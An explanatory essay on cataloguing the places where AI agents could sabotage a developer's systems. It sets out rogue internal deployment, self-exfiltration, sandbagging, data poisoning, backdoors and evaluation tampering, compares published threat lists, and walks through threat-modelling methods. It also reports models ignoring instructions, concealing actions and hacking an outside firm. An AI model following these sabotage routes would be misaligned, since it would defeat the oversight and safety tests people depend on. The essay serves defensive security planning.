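# Cataloguing sabotage opportunities inside AI developers' infrastructure

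## What is being listed, and why it matters who writes the list

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, now use those models to do some of their own work. A model working this way, as an *agent*, receives a task, writes and runs code, reads the results, and continues until it finishes. It works on the company's own computers, with permissions that only employees held a few years ago. An agent with aims its makers never intended, or a disloyal employee, could do lasting damage, such as falsifying a safety test or corrupting the next model's training data.

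A *catalogue* of sabotage opportunities is a structured list of the places in a company's systems where sabotage could happen. Each entry records the conditions the sabotage would require, its consequences, and the safeguards against it. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders begin by mapping the *attack surface*, all the points at which someone could misuse or damage a system. In the AI case, however, the possible attacker is one of the company's own products. It holds a valid login and may have written some of the code meant to restrain it.

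### The systems inside an AI developer

The biggest item is the computing cluster, which consists of many thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres, wired together so they can work on a single training run. A researcher who wants to train or test something submits a job, and a program called the job scheduler decides when and where it runs. The code repositories hold the company's programs and a history of who changed what. Another store holds the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. New models pass through an evaluation pipeline, a series of largely automated tests of what they can do and how dangerous they might be. The permission system covers all of these and determines which files each person or program may read or change, and which jobs they may start.

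Most large software firms have similar infrastructure, but an AI developer's is hard to protect because its parts are so tightly connected. The code for the safety tests is in repositories that AI agents edit every day, and one carelessly granted permission can expose the model weights.

The size of the attack surface depends partly on whether agents only use these systems or also build them. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes both possibilities. In the milder one, agents have roughly the permissions of a machine-learning researcher. They submit jobs, and the infrastructure stops those jobs from affecting anything else. In the worse one, agents rewrite the code for the scheduler, the operating systems and the network equipment, because faster code saves money or new hardware needs new software. This adds a second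 attack surface that is large and hard to understand. The essay leaves open which possibility will happen.

*Internal deployment* means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Anthropic published figures on its internal use of its Claude models in September 2026. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), though people may still take part in the tasks it leads. It has some part in more than 90 per cent of the work (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026), and the company counted over 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform.

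Anthropic produced all of these numbers about itself. The closest thing to an outside check concerns speed, and it too relied on Anthropic's internal data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with that data and concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, called that share very uncertain, and learned from staff that they use the models mainly as assistants.

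### Misalignment, sabotage and insiders

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum with recommendations for the US government, defines an agent as *misaligned* when its goals, and therefore its actions, depart from what its developers or users intended. It defines *sabotage* as an attempt to use one's powers inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with a task, a piece of research or a system. Sabotage can be as crude as deleting code to stop normal operations, but it can also take the form of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than one can while appearing to try.

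The American rules that Apollo Research draws on define an *insider threat* as somebody using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that does harm, so malice is not required. Access can include a special understanding of the organisation, such as where it is weak, as well as passwords and keys. Someone compiling a list from outside may lack that understanding.

Apollo Research argues that AI models now meet both conditions and that the rules mostly miss them, because most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". That seems right, but its memorandum overstates the case by calling the risk from models functionally indistinguishable from the human one. Much of its evidence of models that lie, blackmail or undermine oversight comes from research settings, and Apollo Research acknowledges that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use.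 The risks also differ in scale, because a misaligned model may be running in thousands of copies, unlike a single disloyal employee.

### From a pathway to an opportunity

A *pathway* is a general route from sabotage to serious harm. For example, an agent that prepares training data could slip in material that gives the next model unwanted aims. Someone who has never seen inside an AI company can describe this pathway, because every developer trains its models on data.

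Suppose a company keeps the approved data for its next training run in a shared folder. A setting left over from an earlier project lets every agent on the data team write to that folder, and the training job reads whatever is in the folder when it runs. This is an *opportunity*, a specific place in one company's systems where an agent could follow the pathway, given the actual code, settings and permissions. From the description, an engineer can tell what must stay true (the job reads the data that a person approved), who can change it (everyone with write permission, human or agent) and how a breach would show (the contents no longer match the approved copy). An opportunity is therefore specific enough to fix, while a pathway alone is only specific enough to discuss.

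*Security invariants* are properties that must always hold. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, which also contains one of several published lists of pathways, gives examples: the monitoring system covers every agent that the company uses internally, agents work only with the permissions they have been assigned, and no model runs outside the developer's servers. These are also general until somebody ties them to a specific system. Checking that every internal agent is monitored, for example, requires knowing all the ways to start an agent at that company, including the ones that a team set up for a deadline and forgot.

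### Two essays of 2024

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which works on safety measures that should hold up even if AI models try to subvert them. In 2024 he called the failure that worried him most a *rogue deployment*. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines this as any running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. It is external if someone, or the model itself, has taken the weights elsewhere. A *rogue internal deployment* runs on the developer's own computers without the developer's knowledge or safety measures.

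To cause a catastrophe, an attacker has to amass wealth, weapons or influence on a huge scale. An AI of roughly human ability would need a great many steps to do that, and each step gives the monitors another chance to notice. Setting up an unmonitored copy may take very few steps, and once the copy exists, the monitors get no more chances. Shlegeris therefore split the developer's task in two: showing that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and that no rogue deployment can begin while they are in place. People tend to leave the second task to the security team, but he thought safety researchers should treat both as theirs.

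His list of suspects included the model itself, outside hackers who run the model on the developer's own servers because they cannot steal the weights, senior leaders in a power struggle, and employees who skip safety steps out of laziness. The same weak spot can let any of them cause harm, so a catalogue drawn up with misaligned AI in mind is also useful against people. Shlegeris suggested that defences against rogue staff and outside attackers might mostly suffice against scheming AIs of human-level ability.

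In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a model copy inside the data centre is more worrying than one that has escaped because the computing power is inside. An escaped model starts with no money or machines, and perhaps ten copies can run, while the data centre might have room for 100,000. On the other hand, as the 2024 essay mentions, the company knows where its data centre is and can switch it off.

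Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, described a slower kind of damage in the same year. He imagined a company that uses a model to run alignment research, meaning research on how to give models the goals their developers intend. The model secretly has a goal of its own and spoils the experiments that would reveal it. Staff find some of the errors but assume they are ordinary mistakes. The model never breaks through a security barrier. Hubinger expected that a far more capable system might do the final harm, but that things would have gone wrong earlier, around the time AI takes over most alignment research from people.

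He also sketched one of the first proposals for finding these weak points systematically, a war game in which a model looks for any strategy that would get a misaligned system past the company's checks. He thought a developer would do best to set the game in its own organisation, because its insiders know its workings far better than those of, say, a government department.

Shlegeris's example is mostly *concentrated* sabotage, where a few decisive actions do the harm, while Hubinger's is *diffuse* sabotage, which needs many small ones. Redwood Research argues that when a few actions are enough, the company should sometimes hold suspicious actions until someone has looked at them, whereas slower harms often leave time for review afterwards. One reader of its essay objected that the number of actions needed doesn't determine how long the company has to respond. A single poisoned batch of data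 might be disastrous, yet the company has plenty of time to catch it before training begins. The objection seems sound, and it is a reason to record, for each opportunity, how long the company would have to react.

### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Shlegeris later connected all this to a distinction from ordinary computer security. Security from outsiders relies on fixed, automatic barriers. A Facebook user must not be able to open a stranger's private messages by typing something into the box for a new post, and a customer running code on a machine rented from Amazon's cloud service must not be able to read another customer's private storage. Barriers are necessary because there are far too many users for anyone to review what they do, and feasible because users need only a narrow kind of access.

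Some engineers at those companies can reach the machines that hold user data, and any engineer might add harmful behaviour to the code they write. Because engineers need wide access to do their jobs, the company relies on other people to check their work. A second engineer approves sensitive commands, and a reviewer reads new code before it runs anywhere near private data. This security from insiders works partly because engineers are few, and partly because a company can dismiss or prosecute the ones it catches, which stops them from trying repeatedly. Shlegeris acknowledges that security from insiders and security from outsiders overlap. Firms also give staff pre-set, safe commands where they can, and they pay people to investigate odd behaviour by outsiders.

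Shlegeris argues that AI agents combine the hard parts of securing both engineers and users. They need an engineer's broad, detailed access, and they are as hard to keep up with as users because there are so many of them. Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked only about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to company figures reported by Infobae, but that still came to some 21,000 decisions. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), Shlegeris advises treating AIs as potential insider threats. He found that security staff at AI companies often pictured the agents as outsiders behind a small, locked-down interface. He doubted that agents could do a researcher's job through such an interface, though he said he was not sure.

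Several people with a background in corporate IT were unpersuaded. They pointed out that a software team would also work faster if every developer had full control of the live servers and the database, yet most firms do not allow it, and they saw no reason to treat agents differently. One agent can write code in a sealed-off test environment and propose a change that only somebody else has permission to accept. Large companies already deny some administrators access to the logs of their own actions. The machines that run a model can stay separate from the tools that the model uses. An agent will also follow procedures that few people would tolerate, such as requesting permission separately for each of a thousand database rows. Redwood Research concedes something close to this last point, that cheap AI labour may make fine-grained permissions less of a burden.

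These replies have merit, but they depend on workers being independent of one another, which may not be true of AI agents. Splitting a job between an accountant and an electrician protects their employer because the two have different interests and would struggle to agree on a fraud. If both are copies of one model, requiring the second one's approval may add little protection. A firm can also dismiss one bad developer out of a hundred, whereas a fault in the model requires a remedy that affects every copy. Agents could also get more use out of expensive hardware by sharing machines that human researchers keep separate, but Redwood Research points out that the more they share, the harder it becomes to trace what passes between them.

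Some of the practitioners went further and said that an AI is a tool, with no intentions to guard against. This hardly affects the list, because a write permission in the wrong place is dangerous whether the one using it is scheming, stealing or making a mistake.

Giving agents narrow roles would certainly shorten the list of sabotage opportunities, but some would remain, since even an agent with an ordinary researcher's permissions might have the job of producing training data. How short the list gets depends on how a particular company currently sets its permissions, which is hard to learn from outside.

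### Who could write it

The company's own engineers are the obvious people to write the list because they can look up the settings, but they can overlook opportunities for sabotage. Redwood Research's essay on infrastructure drew on conversations with engineers inside AI companies. These engineers were somewhat helpful about their systems but mostly had not thought through what huge numbers of AI agents would do to those systems, and the people who had spent their time imagining the attack worked elsewhere.

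A company that lists its own weak points also has a conflict of interest, because it is assessing its own danger and decides which parts of the assessment the public sees. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and looked at other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding concerns the pace of research, not sabotage, but an outsider who relied on the public version would have underestimated that pace.

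METR also could not pass on everything it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and that reviewers see more clearly when they have more access. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such evaluators would be *partial insiders*, people who are not employees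 but have some of an employee's access or information.

Most people who study these risks have no access to developers' internal systems. They can describe a general pathway well, such as poisoned training data, but it is less clear how close they can get to identifying a specific weakness, such as a shared folder with the wrong setting.

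## The published lists and where they agree

AI developers and outside researchers have so far published lists of pathways, but very few opportunities. Two of these lists are detailed enough to compare closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, wrote one as an outsider. Anthropic wrote the other about itself and has revised it three times since October 2025. The two overlap a good deal. If they were compiled independently, the overlap would be encouraging for anyone trying to guess a company's list from outside.

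### Greenblatt's clusters and ranking

Greenblatt broadened Shlegeris's idea of a rogue deployment. In its essay on prioritising threats, Redwood Research sorts what a misaligned AI might do into three clusters.

One cluster consists of violations of security invariants. A rogue deployment is the extreme case, but the cluster also includes deployments missing only some of their safeguards, agents that acquire unauthorized permissions, and large undeclared training runs. Many of these violations require no hacking in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt treats the theft of a company's research secrets as a borderline case, because the other invariants concern how the company runs its AI systems.

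In another cluster, an AI sabotages work that bears on AI risk while staying within its permissions. The work might be alignment research, security code, the training of the next model, or defences against biological weapons. The AI could make the work fail generally or steer it towards a particular result, such as a successor with a hidden flaw.

The remaining cluster is harm through side effects, where the damage comes from something other than the work itself. For example, an AI might persuade staff to disregard safety concerns, or earn money and spend it on something dangerous. Greenblatt admits the clusters are fuzzy. Stealing research secrets could belong to any of them, and sabotaging security work makes security violations more likely.

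He then ranks what a developer should work on, from most to least important:

1. Preventing or catching rogue internal deployments.
2. Getting useful work, free of sabotage, out of AIs that may be misaligned, starting with safety research that people can easily check.
3. Preventing or catching other security failures, including *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to machines outside the company.
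4. Preventing substantial manipulation of people.
5. Making it harder for AIs to sandbag on tests of their abilities or to manipulate experiments on them.
6. Getting honest work on tasks that are hard to check, such as strategic advice.
7. Preventing large and blatant side effects, such as terrorism or the hacking of other organisations.

Rogue internal deployment ranks above the theft of weights partly because it would give an AI more computing power, as Shlegeris had argued. Greenblatt adds that it would also give the AI privileged access. Suppose an AI uses a quarter of the company's computing power without anyone noticing, and can alter any job in the data centre. It could plan attacks, do its own research, falsify the alignment experiments that might expose it, and tamper with safety techniques as the company applies them. Greenblatt thinks such an AI would have de facto control of the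 company's core operations. An escaped copy would have no privileged access, and developers with far more computing power would probably outpace it.

A company would probably notice the loss of a quarter of its data centre. Greenblatt thinks it could most plausibly miss this once AIs run most of the research with little supervision, because staff will by then know much less about what the machines are doing. Even so, he calls the feasibility of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and wants security experts to study it. He puts the threat at the top of his list because of how bad it would be, and doesn't claim to know how likely it is.

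His ranking also depends on how long the developer would be willing to pause. He assumes the company would pause for about six months to deal with misalignment. If it were less willing, he would put useful work first, since preventing rogue deployments might be infeasible. If a pause of more than five years is likely, he might move self-exfiltration above useful work, because a rogue copy at large could make a long pause unworkable. Self-exfiltration also matters less if the weights are already public or several groups have stolen them. Two people could therefore agree on every pathway and still spend a security budget differently because they disagree about the politics of a pause.

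### Anthropic's nine pathways

Anthropic (2025) published its first list in October 2025, in a pilot risk report on the models it was using that summer, mainly Claude Opus 4. Each pathway on the list is an intermediate outcome that could make a later catastrophe more likely. For most pathways, Anthropic estimates the *frequency* of misaligned actions the model would need to take and the *complexity* of the hardest one.

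*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on a later version of the list, groups eight of the nine into pairs. The first pair concerns safety research. In diffuse sandbagging, the model writes slightly worse code, wastes time on unpromising ideas and offers false conclusions. Each act is simple, but the model would have to do this very often. In targeted sabotage, it plants a few damaging bugs or tampers with a few experiments to reverse their results. This takes few actions but considerable skill.

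Another pair would help future misaligned models. The model could hide weaknesses, known as backdoors, in the company's code that its successors would find more easily than the staff would. It could also poison the data that trains those successors. Two more pathways would take the model out of the developer's control. It could exfiltrate itself and operate independently, or it could set up a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. In the last pair, the model could sabotage research at another AI developer, or influence a major government by shaping the information that reaches officials.

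The ninth pathway was leaks. The model could put internal documents, messages or code on the open internet.

Anthropic focused on its own infrastructure because models receive their most powerful permissions there first and could most easily obtain large amounts of computing power there. The boundaries between its pathways are partly a matter of convention. For example, Anthropic counts a rogue deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage of safety research, so anyone who compares lists only by their headings may see differences that aren't there.

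Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because its staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. The rating relied heavily on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals. The first two claims depended on the model's limited abilities, so the case was bound to weaken as models improved.

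Anthropic's view of weight theft is close to Greenblatt's. The company thought an escaped copy had less potential for catastrophe than most of the other pathways, and that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. It did not confidently rank all nine pathways.

### The missing pathway

By February 2026 the list had shrunk to eight pathways. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of the company's models and several other dangers, contain nearly identical accounts of sabotage, and neither includes a pathway for leaks. Anthropic includes a short section on changes since the pilot, but it describes better monitoring and does not mention the list.

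A likely reason, suggested by the pilot, is that Anthropic had described leaks as the pathway furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. A leak would mainly cause the company to lose its lead over competitors, which raises the risk to the world only if Anthropic's success makes AI safer on balance. The company stated that assumption openly. Someone who rejects it could remove leaks from the list for a different reason, or even welcome some of them.

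Still, dropping leaks was odd, because they were the only one of the nine pathways that needed both few actions and little skill. Anthropic had also judged its protection against leaks the weakest, and thought they were the most likely of the nine to cause a serious incident with Opus 4. So the February list is a poor guide to where an agent could most easily do damage, though it may be a reasonable guide to where the damage would be worst.

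Anthropic's overall rating in February was "very low but not negligible", almost the same wording as in the pilot, but several of the judgements behind it had become less reassuring. In the pilot, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. In February it changed "triple" to "quadruple". It also downgraded monitoring as protection against self-exfiltration from "strong" to "moderate", and added that even an escape that achieves nothing for the model might make the weights easier for thieves to steal. These changes suggest that a rating like "very low" can stay the same while the judgements behind it change quite a lot. They don't prove that the rating should have changed, because Anthropic had also improved its monitors in the meantime.

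### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview and lists six pathways. It omits the two pathways that concern other organisations because Anthropic had released the model only to a small group of customers. The risk rating became "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic gave several reasons. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, and staff let it work more independently. It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not fully reliably. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

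"Targeted sabotage" of safety research also became "targeted undermining", and the definition of the threat now included harmful side effects of misaligned actions, whether or not the model intended to raise the risk. Anthropic had observed that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002 per cent of completions, it was dishonest about this or made its actions harder to notice. Anthropic found no evidence of a hidden goal, but it thought an extreme case could amount to one of the pathways if the model left a permanent weakness behind or started an unmonitored deployment to get around a limit on its permissions. This would be the security failure that Greenblatt fears most, even if the model was only trying to finish its task.

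These changes make the ratings harder to compare, because the "very low" rating in April was for a slightly different risk. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". It also moved from "catastrophic" outcomes to "significantly harmful" ones.

The August 2026 risk report restored the two missing pathways, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which lists all eight. The report used information up to 15 July and focused on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily, but the company had no plans to release it, so a list that covered only public products would have missed it.

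In this report Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* gives recent cybersecurity incidents as the company's reason. One of these was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into it in July during a test of their hacking abilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the attack left Anthropic less confident in its argument that severe misalignment across many situations was unlikely to appear in a model unless somebody trained for it. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from another incident, which involved Mythos 5.

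Anthropic's August list had essentially the same eight headings as its February list. The incidents led Anthropic to change its estimate of the danger, but not to add a pathway.

### The lists side by side

The numbers in the second column are places in Greenblatt's ranking. "No" means only that a list has no separate entry for the pathway.

| Pathway | Redwood Research | Anthropic, Oct 2025 | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Aug 2026 |
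|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Yes (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Yes (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors in the company's code | Partly, as sabotage of security work (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Yes (2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of company information | Partly, as theft of research secrets (3) | Yes | No | No | No |
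| Self-exfiltration | Yes (3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rogue internal deployment | Yes (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influence on government decisions | Partly, as manipulation (4) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of people in general | Yes (4) | No | No | No | No |
| Sandbagging on tests of ability | Yes (5) | No | No | No | No |
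| Attacks on outside organisations | Yes (7) | No | No | No | No |
| Overall risk | No rating | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |

Greenblatt's and Anthropic's lists overlap most on what could go wrong inside the developer. All six pathways that appear in every version of Anthropic's list have at least a rough counterpart in Greenblatt's. Other outsiders' work fits under the same headings. For example, Apollo Research's definition of sabotage covers sandbagging and tampering with research.

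Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Since February, Anthropic has mentioned that manipulating staff could help a model sabotage research or hide a backdoor, though it has no pathway for manipulation alone. It also discusses sandbagging on tests at length, but as something that could make its evidence about a model unreliable.

The row on outside attacks shows a more serious difference. Greenblatt put such attacks last and thought that preventing them was "plausibly very easy" as long as the AI was not in a rogue deployment. Anthropic had no pathway for them at all, yet the Hugging Face attack was one of the events that weakened its confidence in 2026. Both ranked or selected threats by their contribution to the very worst outcomes, and a break-in at one company is far less severe than those. But such an attack can be strong evidence about what a model is disposed to do, which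 is a reason to include it on a list even if the direct damage is limited.

### Whether the agreement means much

These groups had plenty of contact with each other, so the agreement between their lists is weaker evidence that few important pathways are left to find than it would be if they had worked independently.

Four of the five lists in the table are versions of a single Anthropic list, and Anthropic carried much of the wording over from one to the next. The first three, for example, all describe a model "taking easy opportunities to act inept". A row with four "yes" entries means that Anthropic kept a pathway, which is much weaker evidence than four groups each thinking of it.

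The links between Anthropic and the outsiders are close too. Hubinger's 2024 scenario of spoiled alignment experiments closely resembles Anthropic's pathways on safety research. He was later one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). METR reviewed the report externally, and Anthropic edited it in response to both reviews. The report's appendix has an entry for an evaluation by Apollo Research. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage, "exploit, manipulate, or tamper", uses the same three verbs as Apollo Research's, so one probably borrowed from the other or both borrowed from somebody else.

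Anthropic also knew Greenblatt's research. It used his work on how well models do mathematics without writing out their reasoning, and cited a paper by him and colleagues for an example of information that can trigger misalignment. Neither citation is about his list of threats, so they do not show that Anthropic copied his clusters.

None of this is improper. Outside review probably made Anthropic's report better, and a small field would waste a lot of effort if its members ignored one another. But a pathway that nobody in this group had thought of would be missing from every list, so the lists' agreement doesn't show that they are complete.

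The lists would probably still agree in part if their authors had worked independently. Every developer has weights to protect, data to train on and tests that it needs to trust, so anyone who understands how companies build models could work out the main threats to these. Shlegeris had also described rogue internal deployments in public more than a year before Anthropic's first list. Outsiders therefore seem able to name most of the main pathways that a developer names, partly because outsiders helped to popularise them. This doesn't mean that the list of pathways is complete, and it provides very little information about opportunities.

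### What the authors leave out

Greenblatt restricts himself to threats from misaligned AI that could plausibly increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He mentions only in passing that people might run a rogue deployment. Anthropic excluded threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role, so its pathways also leave out disloyal employees. Shlegeris's 2024 list of suspects is broader in this respect, since it includes hackers and feuding executives. Human threats are a large omission from the other two lists, because a catalogue should help against people as well as AI agents.

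Anthropic also says little about harm through its customers, apart from its two pathways on governments and other developers. It explained in the pilot that customers can connect Claude to any powerful system and may not tell the company what that system can do. Outside researchers working with those customers might learn more about these uses.

Anthropic also left some material out of the published versions. In the pilot it withheld one safeguard against diffuse sandbagging and some details of how it filters training data, although METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read them. An outsider would need details like these to get from a pathway to an opportunity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information the company disclosed in August. That reaction assumed the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders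 cannot check by reading the report.

Anthropic accepts that there may be pathways it has not listed. It expected the overwhelming majority of the risk in question to pass through one of its listed outcomes, or through "some similar" outcome that the same safeguards would address. It repeated this expectation in October, February and April, as the list went from nine pathways to eight to six. The fall to six reflected a narrower scope, since few customers had the model, but the expectation clearly depends heavily on how broadly "similar" is read.

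By August the company had included the gap in its calculations. It divided the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts: harm from naturally arising misalignment through listed pathways, harm from naturally arising misalignment through unlisted pathways, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered. It judged the second part to be low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument for this unsatisfying. In its summary, the argument is that the company tried its best to think of pathways and came up with the listed ones.

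The criticism is right that effort alone cannot show that a list is complete. Anthropic makes a better argument in its earlier reports, that many safeguards work whatever the pathway. A model that needs dozens of suspicious actions to reach its goal will probably be detected, even if nobody foresaw the goal. But this argument is weak for harm that takes only one or two simple actions. Leaks were one such pathway, and when Anthropic still listed them, it rated its monitoring against them as weak.

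## How a list is built, and how to estimate what it misses

A safety researcher can list pathways by thinking about how AI companies work in general. Listing opportunities takes more work, because somebody has to go through a particular company's systems one at a time, fill in the same fields for each, and follow up on any they cannot fill in. The procedure comes largely from *threat modelling*, the computer security practice of working out how people could misuse a system, preferably before anyone builds it.

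*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as four questions, taken from Shostack, who headed a threat-modelling unit at Microsoft. People should ask what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they have done the job well enough. The last question is hard to answer for any catalogue, because the catalogue doesn't show which entries nobody thought of.

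### The fields of an entry

An entry starts with an *asset*, something the company must not lose or have corrupted, such as model weights or the test results that managers rely on when they decide whether to release a model. The entry then states a security invariant, a condition that must always hold to protect the asset. The invariant should be specific enough for somebody to check it and find it false. One edited file would refute "nobody can alter a model's answers after the test ends", but no single observation would refute "our evaluations are secure".

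The analyst then looks for everything that could make the invariant false. This is probably the longest part of the work, because it covers programs and settings as well as people and agents. A script that copies files overnight, for example, may have broader permissions than any employee. For each item, the analyst records the permissions and the knowledge an attacker would need, in separate fields because they call for different remedies. A company can withdraw a permission in minutes, but it cannot easily keep an agent's successors from knowing what is in a repository they all read.

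The remaining fields are the trace that a breach would leave, the consequence, and the safeguard. A trace is only useful if somebody looks at it, so the entry should name both the record and the person or program that checks it. The consequence should include how much time the company would have to react. The safeguard comes last because it should follow from the other fields. Someone who starts from the existing safeguards is likely to list only the dangers those safeguards already address.

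### An entry for an invented company

Tarn Labs, an invented company, trains large models and tests each one on questions about dangerous subjects before releasing it. A program called the test runner stores every answer. A scoring program marks the answers, and a short script averages the marks and puts the result into a report. A committee uses the report to decide whether to release the model. AI agents maintain all of this code and may approve one another's changes. The invariant is that reported evaluation scores match the raw results.

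"Match" needs a definition before anyone can check for one. At Tarn, a score matches if it comes from the model version the company intends to release, covers every question in the set, and follows the marking rule the committee approved. Without the second condition, a correctly calculated score could count as a match even if it left out a tenth of the test.

| Field | Tarn's entry | Can an outsider fill it in? |
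|---|---|---|
| Asset | The score that the committee uses to decide on release | Yes |
| Invariant | Reported evaluation scores match the raw results | Yes |
| What can change it | The stored answers, the scoring program, its settings, the averaging script and the report; 11 engineers and about 300 agents can edit at least one of these | The parts, roughly; the people and agents, no |
| Permission needed | Write access to the evaluation repository and one approval, which another agent can give | No |
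| Knowledge needed | Which tests the committee takes most seriously, and what score would stop a release | Partly, if the company publishes its thresholds |
| Trace | An entry in the repository's history, and a gap between the reported score and one recalculated from the stored answers; at present nobody recalculates | Only what traces there ought to be |
| Consequence | Tarn releases a model that is more dangerous than the committee believes; there are about two weeks between the test and the release | The harm, yes; the time, no |
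| Safeguard | A copy of the answers that nobody can alter, and a separate recalculation before the committee meets | Can propose one, but cannot tell whether it exists |

An outsider can fill in the asset and invariant fields because every developer tests its models and needs the reported scores to be right. The permission field stays blank, and most of the others are half empty. The missing details are mainly those that would turn the pathway, falsified safety tests, into an opportunity at Tarn.

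The outsider's half-finished entry is still useful, because each blank can become a question for whoever runs the evaluation system:

- Who can change the stored answers, the scoring program or its settings, counting agents and automatic accounts?
- Can the same person, or two copies of the same model, both make a change and approve it?
- Can anyone alter the answers after the test has ended?
- Does anybody recalculate the score, and from which copy of the answers?
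- If last month's score was wrong, which record would reveal it, and who reads that record?

Tarn can use these answers to work out what safeguard it needs. The test runner could write a second copy of the model's answers to a store that neither the agents nor the evaluation team can alter. Somebody outside the team would recalculate the score with a saved version of the scoring program, and the committee would not meet until the two scores agreed. This would catch accidental bugs as well as deliberate tampering. It would not catch a model that sandbags, because its poor answers would be genuine raw results, so sandbagging needs its own entry. The second store and the saved program also need entries, because they are now assets too.

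### Attack trees, STRIDE and ATT&CK

The Tarn entry began with a known invariant, and computer security has several methods for finding others that nobody has thought of yet.

An *attack tree* starts from the harm and works down. At Tarn, the top of the tree is "the committee sees a wrong score". Below it are the ways this could happen: somebody alters the stored answers, the way the program marks them, or the figure in the report. Any one of these is enough, so they go under an OR node, and Tarn has to block them all. Changing how the program marks the answers is harder, because it only works if someone makes the change, a reviewer approves it, and nobody recalculates the score before the committee meets. These conditions go under an AND node, so Tarn can block the whole branch by making any one of them impossible.

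Chances also combine differently under the two kinds of node. Under an OR node they roughly add up, so three branches at one in a hundred each give a total of almost three in a hundred. Under an AND node they multiply if the failures are independent. If a reviewer at Tarn misses one bad change in ten and a recalculation misses one wrong score in ten, a bad change gets past both once in a hundred times. But if copies of one model do both jobs and tend to miss the same things, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A tree drawn with AI agents in mind should therefore record which checks under an AND node depend on the same model.

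Microsoft's method, STRIDE, starts from a drawing of the system instead. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, set out its steps. The analyst draws a *data flow diagram*, which shows the users, the programs, the stores of data and the flows between them, and writes down any security assumptions, such as whether users have to log in. Each element on the drawing is then open to some of six kinds of threat, whose initials give the method its name:

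- *Spoofing*: pretending to be another user or program.
- *Tampering*: changing data or code illegitimately.
- *Repudiation*: being able to deny having done something.
- *Information disclosure*: obtaining information that one is not supposed to see.
- *Denial of service*: making a system unavailable to the people who need it.
- *Elevation of privilege*: gaining permissions that one should not have.

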